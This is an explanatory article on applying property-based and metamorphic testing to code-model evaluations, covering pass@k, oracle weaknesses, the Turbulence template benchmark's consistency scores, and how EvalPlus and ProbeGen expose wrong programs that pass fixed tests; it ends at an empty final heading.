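# Property-Based and Metamorphic Testing of Code-Model Evaluations: Do Scores Hold Across Variants of a Task?

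## What are property-based and metamorphic testing, and how do they apply to code models?

Property-based testing and metamorphic testing are software engineering methods for checking a program on many inputs without writing down the right output for each one. In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that the program must obey on every valid input, and a tool searches for an input on which the program breaks it. In metamorphic testing, the rule covers several runs of the program and specifies how the output must change, if at all, when the input changes in a given way. Both methods date from around 2000. Researchers now also apply them to code models (language models that write, repair or analyse programs) and to the benchmarks that rank those models.

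### Fixed benchmark items and pass@1

Most coding benchmarks give every model the same fixed set of items, each with one task text and a way to check answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced a widely used example, HumanEval, along with Codex, an early code model from OpenAI. HumanEval contains 164 hand-written Python problems. For each one, the model receives a function's name, its arguments and a short description, and must write the body. An average of 7.7 unit tests per problem then check the code. In one problem, the function must return the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting from zero, so [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12.

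A model draws its text at random, so the same problem can yield a correct program on one attempt and a faulty one on the next. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 answers per problem, counted the c answers that passed every test, and computed

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n all fail, which makes the bracket the chance that at least one of them passes. If 34 of 200 answers pass, pass@10 for that problem is about 0.85, while pass@1 is simply 34/200, or 0.17. Evaluators who draw only one answer per problem get pass@1 as the plain share of problems passed. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), on code generation in several programming languages, still defines its main score this way.

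An average of this kind can hide large differences between problems. The largest Codex model had a 0.9 chance of passing one HumanEval problem with a single answer, 0.17 on the problem about odd numbers, and 0.005 on a problem about decoding a scrambled string. The mean is 0.36, which isn't close to any of the three. With only one answer per problem, it is also impossible to tell a lucky pass at 0.17 from a routine pass at 0.9.

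Drawing more samples reduces the effect of luck, but it does not show what would happen if the function had to sum the even numbers at odd positions, or if the description used other words, because all 200 answers respond to the same text. The model may have a general method for such lists, or its training data may have included this problem and its solution, which researchers call contamination. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand to avoid contamination, because they had found more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces, but HumanEval has itself been public since 2021.

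### The oracle problem

The natural remedy is to replace each item with a family of similar ones, but marking the answers is difficult. In testing, an "oracle" is whatever decides whether an output is correct, and the oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or when using one takes too many resources. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) shows that even a familiar function can have this problem, since nobody can tell at sight whether the sine of 12 is −0.5365. Shortest paths are even harder to check. Confirming by brute force that a route through a large network is the shortest means listing all the routes, and their number grows exponentially with the size of the network.

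Anyone who wants to enlarge a benchmark faces the same difficulty. At HumanEval's rate of 7.7 tests per problem, a thousand variants of each of its 164 problems would need more than 1.2 million tests, each with a correct expected output, which is too many to write by hand. Testers can instead compare a solution's outputs with those of a second program that is slow but plainly correct. They can also check properties and metamorphic relations, which work even where no such second program exists.

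### Property-based testing

Claessen and Hughes (2000) described QuickCheck, the Haskell tool that made the method popular. Hypothesis is a widely used library of the same kind for Python. Sorting a list of numbers shows how both work.

The tester first states what must hold for every list. The output must be in ascending order, and it must contain exactly the elements of the input, each as often as before. Both conditions are necessary because a function that always returns an empty list meets the first, and one that returns its input unchanged meets the second. Small errors in stating the conditions can also let bugs through. The example on the front page of Hypothesis compares the *set* of input elements with the set of output elements. Sets ignore repetition, so a faulty sort that turned [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] would pass.

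Next, a generator produces random inputs, such as the integers 0, −18588 and −672780074 printed in the Hypothesis tutorial. QuickCheck runs 100 tests by default, starting with small inputs and moving to larger ones. How often the generator produces each kind of input affects how well the tests check the code. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list by generating random lists and discarding the unsorted ones. All 100 tests passed, but 81 of them used lists with at most one element, because short lists are far more likely to be sorted by accident. They counted the other 19 as fairly strong evidence that the function was correct, but worried that very short lists made up so much of the test, since a faulty insertion function can easily work on those and fail only on longer ones. They solved this with a generator that makes sorted lists directly. They also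 point out that random testing works best when the test inputs follow the distribution of inputs in actual use, which someone writing a reusable function usually does not know.

The tool then runs the program on each input and checks the property. Even a hundred passes are only evidence that the property holds, but a single failure proves that the program violates it. The failing input may be long and full of irrelevant detail, so in the last step, called shrinking, the tool looks for a simpler input that still fails. Andy Gill, an early user of QuickCheck, added shrinking by telling the tool how to derive smaller values from a given value, such as a tree's branches from the tree. *Test-case reduction via test-case generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) explains that Hypothesis instead simplifies the sequence of random choices behind the failing input and generates a new input from the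 simpler sequence, repeating this as long as the failure persists. This method needs no special rule for each type of data.

The project's description of Hypothesis includes a sorting function that sorts in descending order and then reverses the result. Its output can differ from that of Python's built-in sort, and Hypothesis reduces the failing input to [0, nan]. The value nan, "not a number", is neither smaller nor larger than any number, so a list that contains it has no ascending order. For the same reason, Python's built-in sort would also fail the front-page test on [0, nan]. That failure would be the fault of the tester, who must either exclude nan or decide where it belongs.

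Wrong properties are common enough to matter. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent (a code model that works in a loop with tools) write Hypothesis tests for 100 Python packages. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 of its bug reports and judged 56% valid. The property that Easter falls on a Sunday seemed safe, but a date library violated it for the Julian calendar in various years. The library's maintainers replied that this was intended, because the calendars differ.

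### Metamorphic testing

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed deriving new tests from those a program had already passed, which testers usually set aside. The expected result of each new test follows from the old result. A later review with the same main title (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) gives the definition now in use. A metamorphic relation for a function f is a necessary property of f that involves two or more inputs x₁, …, xₙ and their outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ).

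The standard example of a metamorphic relation is sin(x) = sin(π − x). A tester who doesn't know the sine of 12 can still run the program on 12 and on π − 12. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong. Every sine also lies between −1 and 1, but the review does not count this property as a metamorphic relation because it concerns one input at a time.

Satisfying such relations is necessary for a program to be correct, but not sufficient. For example, a program that returns 0 for every input satisfies both sin(x) = sin(π − x) and sin(−x) = −sin(x). In practice, a few dissimilar relations can still reveal most faults. The review cites an experiment on six programs in which an average of three to six relations revealed at least 90% of the faults a full oracle could have detected.

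A metamorphic relation can reveal a fault even when the answer is easy to check, as an example in the 1998 report shows. The program solves a system of linear equations by Gaussian elimination, and its solution can be checked by substituting it back into the equations. Chen and colleagues planted an error in the step that picks the row to work with. They chose a system of three equations for which the faulty program still gave the correct solution, (0, 0, 1/3), so substitution revealed no error. The order of the equations cannot affect their solution, but when Chen and colleagues swapped the second and third equations, the program reported that there was no solution. The report also uses a relation in which the output should change. Swapping two columns of coefficients is equivalent to renaming two unknowns, so the same two entries of the solution must also swap.

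The two methods overlap because a metamorphic relation can serve as the property in a tool such as Hypothesis, which then generates the values of x. Maaz and colleagues included the sine relation among the patterns they told their agent to look for.

### Testing the program and testing the model

With code models there are two things to test, and the literature uses the same vocabulary for both.

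One thing these methods can test is the program that the model wrote. The task stays fixed, the inputs are lists or numbers, and the program fails if it violates a property. Maaz and colleagues describe a 2025 system by He and others in which one language model writes candidate code and another derives properties from the problem description. The first model then uses any failures to try again. Better checks make a passing result more trustworthy, but the result still covers only one task.

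The other is the model. In this case, the input x is the task text or the code that comes with it, and f(x) is the model's answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies that work this way. In a typical one, the researchers rewrite a piece of code without altering its behaviour, for instance by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and check whether the model still gives the same verdict on it. All 45 studies concern robustness, meaning the stability of answers under changes that should not matter. The wider field is growing quickly. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers 93 studies, some that test language models and some that use them for testing. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud,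 Gupta and colleagues, 2026) borrows the word "generator" from property-based testing to describe a program that draws random variants of a code repository.

A code model is harder to test this way than a sine function. It gives different answers to the same input, so a pass on the original and a failure on the variant may be chance, as Mahmud and colleagues stress. An evaluation therefore has to compare success rates over repeated runs. Two correct programs can also differ in every line, so the evaluation has to compare their behaviour rather than their text. And a model can be perfectly consistent by making the same mistake every time, so measuring stability can't replace measuring correctness. For these reasons, an evaluation that varies the task usually also needs an automatic check on each program the model writes.

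### Three kinds of family

A seed task is the original item that variants are made from, and a family is all the variants of one seed. Families differ in how their variants relate to one another, and the HumanEval problem about odd numbers at even positions can illustrate each kind of family.

In a same-answer family, every variant has the same correct answer. An evaluator might reword the description or rename the argument, and the original tests still apply. When the task includes existing code, semantics-preserving transformations, which rewrite code without changing its behaviour, produce such families. The counterpart in Gaussian elimination is reordering the equations.

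In a known-change family, the answer changes in a way the evaluator can work out from the seed. If the function must now return twice the sum, every expected output doubles, so [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 24. This case corresponds to the swapped columns.

Researchers in natural language processing built families on both patterns before the idea became common for code models. To create contrast sets, Gardner and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test items from ten existing datasets, usually changing the correct label. They then counted how often a model got every item in a set right. CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), drew more explicitly on software testing. Its invariance tests change something irrelevant, such as a place name in a message to an airline, and require the same prediction. Its directional tests make a change with a known effect. For example, adding an insult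 to a message must not make a sentiment model rate it as more positive.

The variants in a template family are different tasks. The evaluator leaves gaps in the text, for example "return the sum of the elements at positions divisible by *m* that leave remainder *r* when divided by *d*", and fills them with numbers. The seed is the case *m* = 2, *r* = 1, *d* = 2. With *m* = 3, *r* = 2 and *d* = 5, the list [7, 1, 4, 12, 8] gives 19. The Turbulence benchmark consists of such templates. A reference solution with the same gaps can mark every variant, so building the oracle takes little work.

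Comparing tasks from a template, though, supports weaker conclusions. If two answers in a same-answer or known-change family break the relation, the evaluator knows without an oracle that at least one is wrong. Two tasks from a template have no such relation, so a correct program for *m* = 2 and a faulty one for *m* = 3 do not contradict each other, and each needs its own check. The comparison is interesting because a programmer who understands the first task ought to manage the second. That expectation is reasonable for most parameter values but doubtful for some. Setting *m* = 1 removes the condition on positions and makes the task easier, while any *r* at least as large as *d* makes the answer 0 for every list. Uneven results across a template family may therefore mean that the model lacks a general method, or only that some of the tasks are harder than others.

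## What happens when only the values in a programming question change?

The Turbulence benchmark applies the template method to short Python exercises. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson (2025) used it in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs* to test 22 code models on 6,000 variants (they call a family a "neighbourhood"). Every model solved some variants of a question while failing others on every attempt. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores are out of date.

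### A template and its checks

One template specifies a function, `sum_even_ints_inclusive`, that takes a list of integers and returns the sum of the even ones from index *p1* to index *p2* inclusive, or 0 if there are none. Python indexes start at 0, so with *p1* = 1 and *p2* = 8 the list [3, 4, 6, 7, 2, 9, 8, 5, 10, 12] gives 4 + 6 + 2 + 8 + 10 = 30.

In Turbulence, the numbers *p1* and *p2* are part of the question and the list is the function's only argument, so each new pair of numbers requires a new program. A programmer would normally make *p1* and *p2* arguments too, so that one program could handle every range.

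Each template has a constraint that rules out senseless values. Here *p2* must be at least *p1*, and neither may be negative. The paper is inconsistent about whether *p1* may be 0. A generator draws random numbers of one to three digits and draws again if a pair breaks the constraint or has already come up.

The oracle has the same gaps as the question and consists of three parts:

- A fixed set of tests. One of them builds a list of odd numbers from −10001 up to just below ten times *p2* and requires the answer 0. For *p2* = 8 the list ends at 79.
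- A model solution, which cuts out the slice `lst[p1 : p2 + 1]` and adds up its even numbers.
- A random input generator, which supplies further lists.

The software first checks that a model's answer is valid Python and contains a function with the right name and number of arguments. It then runs the fixed tests. Finally, it runs the answer and the reference solution on the same random lists and compares the outputs, a technique called random differential testing. An answer counts as correct only if it passes all three stages.

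No single test would be enough. Suppose a model writes `lst[1:8]`, which stops one position too early. The program returns 20 instead of 30 for the list above, but it passes the test with odd numbers because there are no even numbers to add. Only a list with an even number other than 0 at index 8 can expose the mistake.

A model can also fail because the question is ambiguous. If the template did not say that both ends count, a model could reasonably leave them out. Honarvar and colleagues note that the designer can either state the rule, as they did here, or drop every test with an even number at either end, so that both readings pass.

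To find such problems, they had two experienced Python programmers each solve one variant of every template. They investigated each disagreement between a programmer's solution and the oracle, and as a result reworded 10 question texts and corrected 10 oracles that had bugs or gaps in their coverage. That is a high rate of repair for 60 templates, and such mistakes have a large effect in a benchmark built from templates, since a single faulty oracle would have graded 22,000 answers in the main experiment. Faults that appear only at unusual values may have survived, because each programmer solved only one variant per template.

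### Three scores for one family

Suppose an evaluator gives a model M variants of a template and asks for R answers to each. Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if the j-th answer to variant i is correct, and 0 if it is not. Honarvar and colleagues compute three scores for the family:

accuracy = (1 / MR) × Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢⱼ

correctness potential = (1 / M) × (number of variants i with Σⱼ yᵢⱼ ≥ 1)

consistent correctness = (1 / M) × (number of variants i with Σⱼ yᵢⱼ = R)

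Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Correctness potential is the share of variants that the model solved at least once, and consistent correctness is the share it solved every time. An invented example with four variants and five answers to each shows how the three measures differ.

| *p1*, *p2* | Model A, correct answers out of 5 | Model B, correct answers out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
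| 1, 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 12, 40 | 5 | 4 |
| 100, 200 | 5 | 3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 3 |

Both models gave 15 correct answers out of 20, so both have an accuracy of 0.75. Model A solved three of the four variants every time and never solved the fourth, so its correctness potential and consistent correctness are also both 0.75. Model B solved all four variants at least once but only the first one every time, so its correctness potential is 1.00 and its consistent correctness is 0.25. A user of model A needs to know which ranges to avoid, while a user of model B would do better to ask several times and test the results.

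Accuracy is pass@1 averaged over the variants, and correctness potential with R = 5 is the average pass@5, computed from exactly five answers. Pass@k does not provide the third score, consistent correctness. Accuracy always lies between the other two scores. Asking for more answers can only raise correctness potential and lower consistent correctness, so results with different values of R are not comparable.

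### The experiment

Turbulence has 60 templates at a beginner or intermediate level, with 100 variants each. Most involve lists or strings, for example finding palindromes, prime factors or anagrams. For some templates, Honarvar and colleagues first picked a few values by hand, including awkward ones, and then filled the rest of the set with random values. They warn against extending the scores, which are for this mixture of values, to values outside the chosen ranges. To prevent contamination, they wrote the questions themselves and kept them offline until they had run the experiments.

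The 22 models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama-3.1-405B and smaller open models such as StarCoder2-15B. They did not include OpenAI's o1, which writes out long intermediate reasoning before it answers and which Honarvar and colleagues considered the state of the art at the time. The model was already available, but they had no API access to it and could not have afforded it.

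They ran each model at temperature 0 and at its default temperature. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next piece of text. At 0, the model should always choose the most likely one, but answers still varied a little. With five answers per variant at each temperature, this makes 22 × 2 × 6,000 × 5 = 1,320,000 answers.

### High medians and a few bad families

Each combination of model and temperature has 60 accuracy scores, one per family. GPT-4o, GPT-4, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku had median scores above 0.95 at both temperatures. Their scores were also close together, with an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) between 0.09 and 0.21. But each of these five models had 9 to 14 outlier families with scores far below the rest.

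At temperature 0, GPT-4o got 15.68% of all its answers wrong, far more than a median above 0.95 would suggest. Many of the failures fell in a few families, which have little effect on the median.

The strongest models could solve nearly every variant in a typical family within five attempts, with median correctness potential between 0.99 and 1.00, but each still had 8 to 13 outliers. On consistent correctness, GPT-4, GPT-4o and the two Claude models reached medians of 0.98 to 0.99 at temperature 0, with 12 to 14 outliers.

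Weaker models had less consistent results. A middle group that included DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Llama-3.1-405B still had high median accuracy, but interquartile ranges from 0.27 to 0.55. The weakest model, Cohere's Command, had a median accuracy of 0 at temperature 0 and 0.015 at its default temperature.

Honarvar and colleagues also sorted each model's 60 families into four categories. A family is a "perfect success" if every answer is right and a "perfect failure" if every answer is wrong. "Stochastic failure" means the model solved every variant at least once but gave some wrong answers. "Inconsistent generalisation" means the model gave some right answers but failed at least one variant all five times. In the invented example, model A shows inconsistent generalisation and model B shows stochastic failure. The table gives the number of families in each category for five of the models.

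| Model and temperature | Perfect success | Stochastic failure | Inconsistent generalisation | Perfect failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 13 | 26 | 19 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, 0 | 26 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| GPT-4, default | 8 | 29 | 21 | 2 |
| GPT-4, 0 | 25 | 7 | 25 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 18 | 11 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0 | 27 | 3 | 27 | 3 |
| StarCoder2-15B, default | 0 | 9 | 49 | 2 |
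| StarCoder2-15B, 0 | 2 | 0 | 50 | 8 |
| Command, default | 0 | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| Command, 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 37 |

Setting the temperature to 0 doubled GPT-4o's perfect successes from 13 to 26, but its share of wrong answers hardly changed, from 16.23% to 15.68%. A model that gives nearly the same answer each time is consistently right or consistently wrong, so fewer families have mixed results. Statistical tests support this explanation. The lower temperature made at most a small difference to any model's accuracy, but it improved consistent correctness by a medium amount for 7 of the 22 models. Honarvar and colleagues recommend the lower temperature where reproducible behaviour matters.

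One example of stochastic failure came from GPT-4o, on a question that asked for all sequences of neighbouring numbers that multiply to −15 in a circular list, where the last number is followed by the first. Even at temperature 0, GPT-4o wrote a correct program four times and once wrote a different one that handled the circular list wrongly.

Honarvar and colleagues are most interested in inconsistent generalisation. Their example is a template about counting the rectangular blocks in a grid of integers that contain exactly *p* integers. For *p* = 107, Llama-3.1-405B at its default temperature wrote five different programs, all correct. For *p* = 111, it wrote five different programs, all wrong. One of the wrong programs counted only nonzero entries, although the question did not require this. If both variants had the same chance of success, this split would occur at most about once in a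 thousand tries, but Honarvar and colleagues had a very large number of pairs to choose from.

Some families fall into this category without revealing a real gap in a model's ability. A model with a 50% chance of solving each of 100 equally hard variants would have a 96% chance of failing at least one of them five times in a row. On one list template, all 44 combinations of model and temperature were inconsistent in this sense. When such different models all fail some variant in the same family, the more likely explanation is that some values are harder than others, or that a test is wrong for them. Honarvar and colleagues assume the variants are equally hard when they call it implausible that a model able to reason could sum the even numbers for many ranges but not from index 100 to 200.

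### What was wrong with the programs

Across all models and temperatures, 35.33% of answers were wrong. About nine in ten of these were programs that ran but returned the wrong result. Since the random comparison runs last, a program that fails it has already passed the fixed tests. The table gives each kind of failure as a percentage of all answers.

| Model (temperature 0) | Failed a fixed test | Failed only the random comparison | Other errors | All wrong answers |
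|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.38 | 4.37 | 0.83 | 15.58 |
| GPT-4o | 9.23 | 5.41 | 1.04 | 15.68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.97 | 4.23 | 0.42 | 16.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.03 | 9.03 | 1.64 | 17.70 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 16.17 | 7.95 | 0.06 | 24.18 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 32.51 | 5.65 | 4.98 | 43.14 |
| Command | 78.37 | 7.32 | 8.76 | 94.45 |
| Average, all models and both temperatures | 25.55 | 6.92 | 2.86 | 35.33 |

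The random comparison changed the ranking as well as the totals. Claude 3.5 Haiku has the highest error rate of the first four models in the table, but with the fixed tests alone it would have had the lowest, 8.67%, because more than half of its wrong programs failed only on random inputs.

The other errors were mostly type problems such as undefined variables (0.98% of all answers on average), invalid syntax (0.83%), and running out of time or memory (0.55%). Some programs ran out of time or memory because, for instance, they listed a set's subsets one by one just to count them. In a few answers, the function was missing, had the wrong name, or took the wrong number of arguments.

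Honarvar and colleagues noticed that errors in programs that ran but were wrong often involved ranges from 0 to *x*, from *x* to *x*, and from *x* to *x* + 1, whether or not the endpoints were included. They give examples but no failure rate for each kind of range.

In one question, for example, the function had to return all positive integers from index 0 to index 1 of a list, including both ends. For the list [4, 6, 8], the right result is [4, 6]. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's program instead used the values at those positions, 4 and 6, as the ends of the range and returned every whole number from 4 to 6, giving [4, 5, 6].

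Another question asked for the sum of all divisors of a number that lie between 3 and 4, inclusive. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote a function that always returned 0, but it should return 3 for the input 3. Always returning 0 would be right if the range excluded 3 and 4, because no whole number lies between them.

In one of the benchmark's stranger variants, the function must return all elements between index 0 and index 1, excluding both, so the correct program returns an empty list for every input. Hardly anyone would ask such a question, but Honarvar and colleagues included it to test how closely a model follows instructions.

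Some mistakes don't depend on the value in the question. When GPT-3.5 had to find the prime factors of the number at index 85, its program missed the factor 2 if that number was 2. The program would make the same mistake at index 84. Gemini 1.5 Pro had to check whether a list contained at most five pairs of anagrams, but its program counted groups of anagrams instead. Three words that are anagrams of one another form one group but three pairs. With mistakes like these, a family of variants mainly shows how often the model makes them.

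Boundary errors also occur outside templates. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), a study of generated code in several programming languages, found that boundary logic and input handling caused a disproportionate share of failures. A template makes such errors easier to trace because the evaluator knows which value changed.

### Later benchmarks that change values

Turbulence required new templates written by hand. *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) automated the creation of variants from existing problems. It turned a maths question into a short Python program, put new numbers into both the program and the question, and ran the program to get the new answer. The new numbers kept the type and sign of the old ones so that the question's story still made sense. This constraint excludes many of the odd cases found in Turbulence.

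Xu and colleagues also applied their method to CRUXEval, a benchmark in which a model must predict what a Python function returns for a given input. These problems are already code, so running the altered code gives the new answer. Models from the GPT, Llama and Phi families did worse on altered problems, and their scores fell further as the changes demanded more reasoning. Because CRUXEval requires the model to work out the result itself, a drop may come from calculation errors that would not matter if the model were writing a program.

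Other benchmarks change values for different reasons. *PerfCodeBench* (2026) tests whether models can make code run faster. Its variants change the size or density of the input data but keep the function the same, so they show whether a speed-up holds for other workloads. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), agents repair software with a visual interface, and new variants are designed to be harder. For instance, if agents fail a task about selecting items, and the task itself isn't faulty, a new variant can add deeper nesting. Lower scores on these variants are expected, so they are weak evidence about consistency. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tests a more basic requirement, that models copy values into the program unchanged. Its prompts contain lists of numbers with 20 decimal places, and an answer is perfect only if every number appears in the code digit for digit.

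Results for newer models come from data analysis, where a coding agent answers a question by writing and running code on a company's records. Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues (2025) built 450 such tasks for *DABstep* from the work of analysts at the payments company Adyen. One task may be to find fraud rates for September, and others may use July or February, or a different merchant. Egg and colleagues varied the values to make lucky guesses and memorised answers less useful, and to test whether an agent can apply the same steps each time.

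The 450 tasks come from 95 core questions. The 378 hard tasks are variants of only 23 of these, about 16 per question, while the 72 easy tasks each have their own core question and so have no variants. Hard tasks require an agent to combine several data files with a manual on fees. In early 2025, the best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 14.55% of the hard tasks and 76.39% of the easy ones.

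Models from 2026 do much better when they get the right documentation in a usable form. Ye (2026) tested four of them in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* Given only the database's structure, GPT-5.6 solved 37.0% of the hard tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 22.9%. When the agents could look up the meaning of the data one rule at a time, they solved 77.4% and 68.4%. Pasting the whole manual into the prompt helped far less, with scores of 50.3% and 23.8%. The benchmark's correct answers are secret, so Ye reconstructed most of them from public leaderboard files. For two runs with another model, official grading gave hard-task scores about 3 and 6 points lower than Ye's grading did.

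These percentages cover fewer kinds of problem than the number of tasks suggests. After removing merchants, months and other varying details from the questions, Ye found 113 distinct question patterns, 12 of which account for half the benchmark. Of the 332 hard tasks that Ye could grade, 294 concern fees. Another 30 belong to a single family that depends on the fee rules without mentioning them. With three of the four models, no set-up solved more than three of those 30. A model that misses this one connection can lose about nine percentage points on the hard tasks.

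Changing the values also protects less against preparation than against memorised answers. Ye turned the fee rules into two database views (stored queries) that correctly answered all 176 tasks of the five question shapes they covered. GPT-5.6, which had to work out each query from the documentation, solved 94.9% of the same tasks. The top system on the official leaderboard scored 89.95% on the hard tasks. According to Ye, its developers checked candidate helper functions against the benchmark's correct answers, which the rules allow. Changing the month in a question from September to July will defeat an agent that has memorised the September answer, but not one with a helper written for the whole family of questions. Turbulence has the same weakness now that its templates and model solutions are public. A model trained on them could handle values it has never seen without becoming any better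 at other programming tasks.

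## How are the programs that a model writes checked?

A benchmark score depends on the oracle as well as on the model. Allamanis and Yin (2025), in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, describe an extreme case in which a program stores every test input in a dictionary with its expected output. The program passes every fixed test without solving the task. Most wrong programs that pass are less extreme, but they also handle the inputs in the tests and fail on others.

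Suppose a share *s* of a model's programs is correct. The oracle accepts a wrong program with probability *a* and rejects a correct one with probability *r*. Then

measured score = *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*a*.

With *s* = 0.60, *a* = 0.20 and *r* = 0, the score is 0.68. If the oracle also rejects a tenth of the correct programs, the score is 0.62, which is close to the true 0.60 only because the two errors nearly cancel. For a stronger model with *s* = 0.95, the same oracle gives 0.865, because there are few wrong programs to accept and many correct ones to reject. *a* can also differ between models, so weak tests may change their ranking as well as inflate their scores.

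### A faulty function that passes three tests

Problem 58 in HumanEval requires a function that returns the distinct elements two lists have in common, in ascending order. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows a solution by ChatGPT that finds the common elements and sorts them, but then converts the result to a set. Python sets do not preserve order, so the last step can undo the sorting.

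| Input lists | Correct output | ChatGPT's program | Right elements? | Ascending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] | [] | [] | yes | yes |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] | yes | yes |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | yes | yes |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] | yes | no |

The first three rows are HumanEval tests, and the program passes them. The fourth is an input that Liu and colleagues added.

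Checking the property that no element of the output is smaller than the one before it exposes the fault. A weaker property requires only that the output contain exactly the elements found in both lists, each once, and the faulty program satisfies it on every input. Because the program sorts the elements before it makes the set, it also satisfies a plausible metamorphic relation, that swapping the two lists must not change the output.

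Testing the right property can still miss a fault if the inputs are unsuitable. Standard Python places a whole number in a small set according to its remainder after division by 8, so the numbers from 0 to 7 come out in ascending order, but 8 comes out first. A generator that drew only numbers from 0 to 7 could run forever without exposing a program that wrongly relies on a set to sort its output.

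### Four kinds of oracle

An evaluator can check a program in four main ways. They differ in what they require and in the mistakes they make.

| Oracle | What it requires | Wrong programs it accepts | Correct programs it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Inputs with expected outputs | Those that fail only on other inputs | Those that differ from a mistaken or needlessly specific expected output |
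| Random differential testing | A reference program and a generator | Those that fail only on inputs the generator rarely draws, or that share a fault with the reference | Those that differ from the reference where the task allows it, or on invalid inputs |
| Properties without a reference | True statements about the output and a generator | Those that violate none of the stated properties | Those that violate a false property |
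| Search for a difference | A reference program and a tool that looks for revealing inputs | Those whose faults the search does not find in time, or that share a fault with the reference | The same as for random differential testing |

Allamanis and Yin compared three of these oracles, leaving out properties without a reference. They had several models write roughly 10,000 solutions to problems from LBPP, a Python benchmark with fixed tests and reference solutions. To get varied mistakes, they told the models to answer as, for example, a "careless" or "rushed" programmer.

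ProbeGen, a search method, gives a language model the code of both the solution and the reference. The model writes inputs that might make the two programs produce different outputs, receives the outputs, and tries again, with at most 21 model calls per solution. A further call discards differences that do not matter, such as [3, 4] versus [4, 3] when the task does not specify an order.

ProbeGen found a difference in 24.3% of the solutions that had passed the fixed tests. Allamanis and Yin checked a sample by hand and judged 77.1% of the differences valid, which lowers the estimate to 18.7%. The estimate would probably be lower for a model meant to write correct code. ProbeGen also missed faults, since about 15% of the solutions in which it found no difference had failed the fixed tests.

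Random differential testing did worse both at accepting correct solutions and at rejecting wrong ones. Hypothesis generated inputs using only their declared types, with three minutes of processor time per solution. Among the solutions that both methods could run, it reported a difference in 72% of those that had passed the fixed tests. Many of these differences were irrelevant, because types alone do not exclude senseless inputs such as a negative number of students. Of the solutions it accepted, 41% had failed the fixed tests. The method depends on an input generator fitted to the task, which is why each Turbulence template came with its own.

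A poor input generator can make a benchmark's scores too high. KernelBench tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that its random tests overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. They recommend varying the type, range and memory layout of the inputs, and using inputs that affect the output. For example, the function relu returns 0 for every negative number, so a program that always returns 0 passes every test that uses only negative inputs.

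### EvalPlus and the HumanEval scores

In 2023, Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to find out how many wrong programs HumanEval was accepting. They gave ChatGPT each problem's reference solution and a few existing inputs, and it generated about 30 new inputs. A mutation program then produced about 1,000 more per problem by altering these according to their type, for instance by changing a number by 1 or by removing, repeating or replacing an item in a list.

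Liu and colleagues wrote explicit conditions on valid inputs, such as *n* > 0, for 83 of the 164 problems, and discarded inputs that violated these conditions. They ran each model's program and the reference program on the remaining inputs and compared the outputs. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6, by their count, to 764.1.

With one answer per problem, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, fell only from 71.3% to 67.1%, which moved it ahead of ChatGPT. These models are long out of date, but the result explains why later evaluators stopped trusting only a few tests.

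Most of the 764 tests were redundant. Liu and colleagues selected small subsets in several ways and measured how much of the drop in score each one preserved. GPT-4 scored 86.0%, almost its original score, on a subset that covered the same branches of the reference solution as the full set. It scored 78.7% on a subset of about 14 tests per problem, chosen to catch wrong programs written by other models. Running a line of code is evidently much easier than revealing a fault in it. *Etna* (2026), which describes a platform for comparing generators, therefore measures them by how many planted faults they detect rather than by code coverage.

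Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the benchmark's 164 references (11%). One was meant to recognise valid dates, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject the 31st of every month. If they had used it as the oracle, a correct program would have been marked wrong for accepting 31 December 1999. They rewrote all 164 references before comparing any outputs.

### Tests for coding agents

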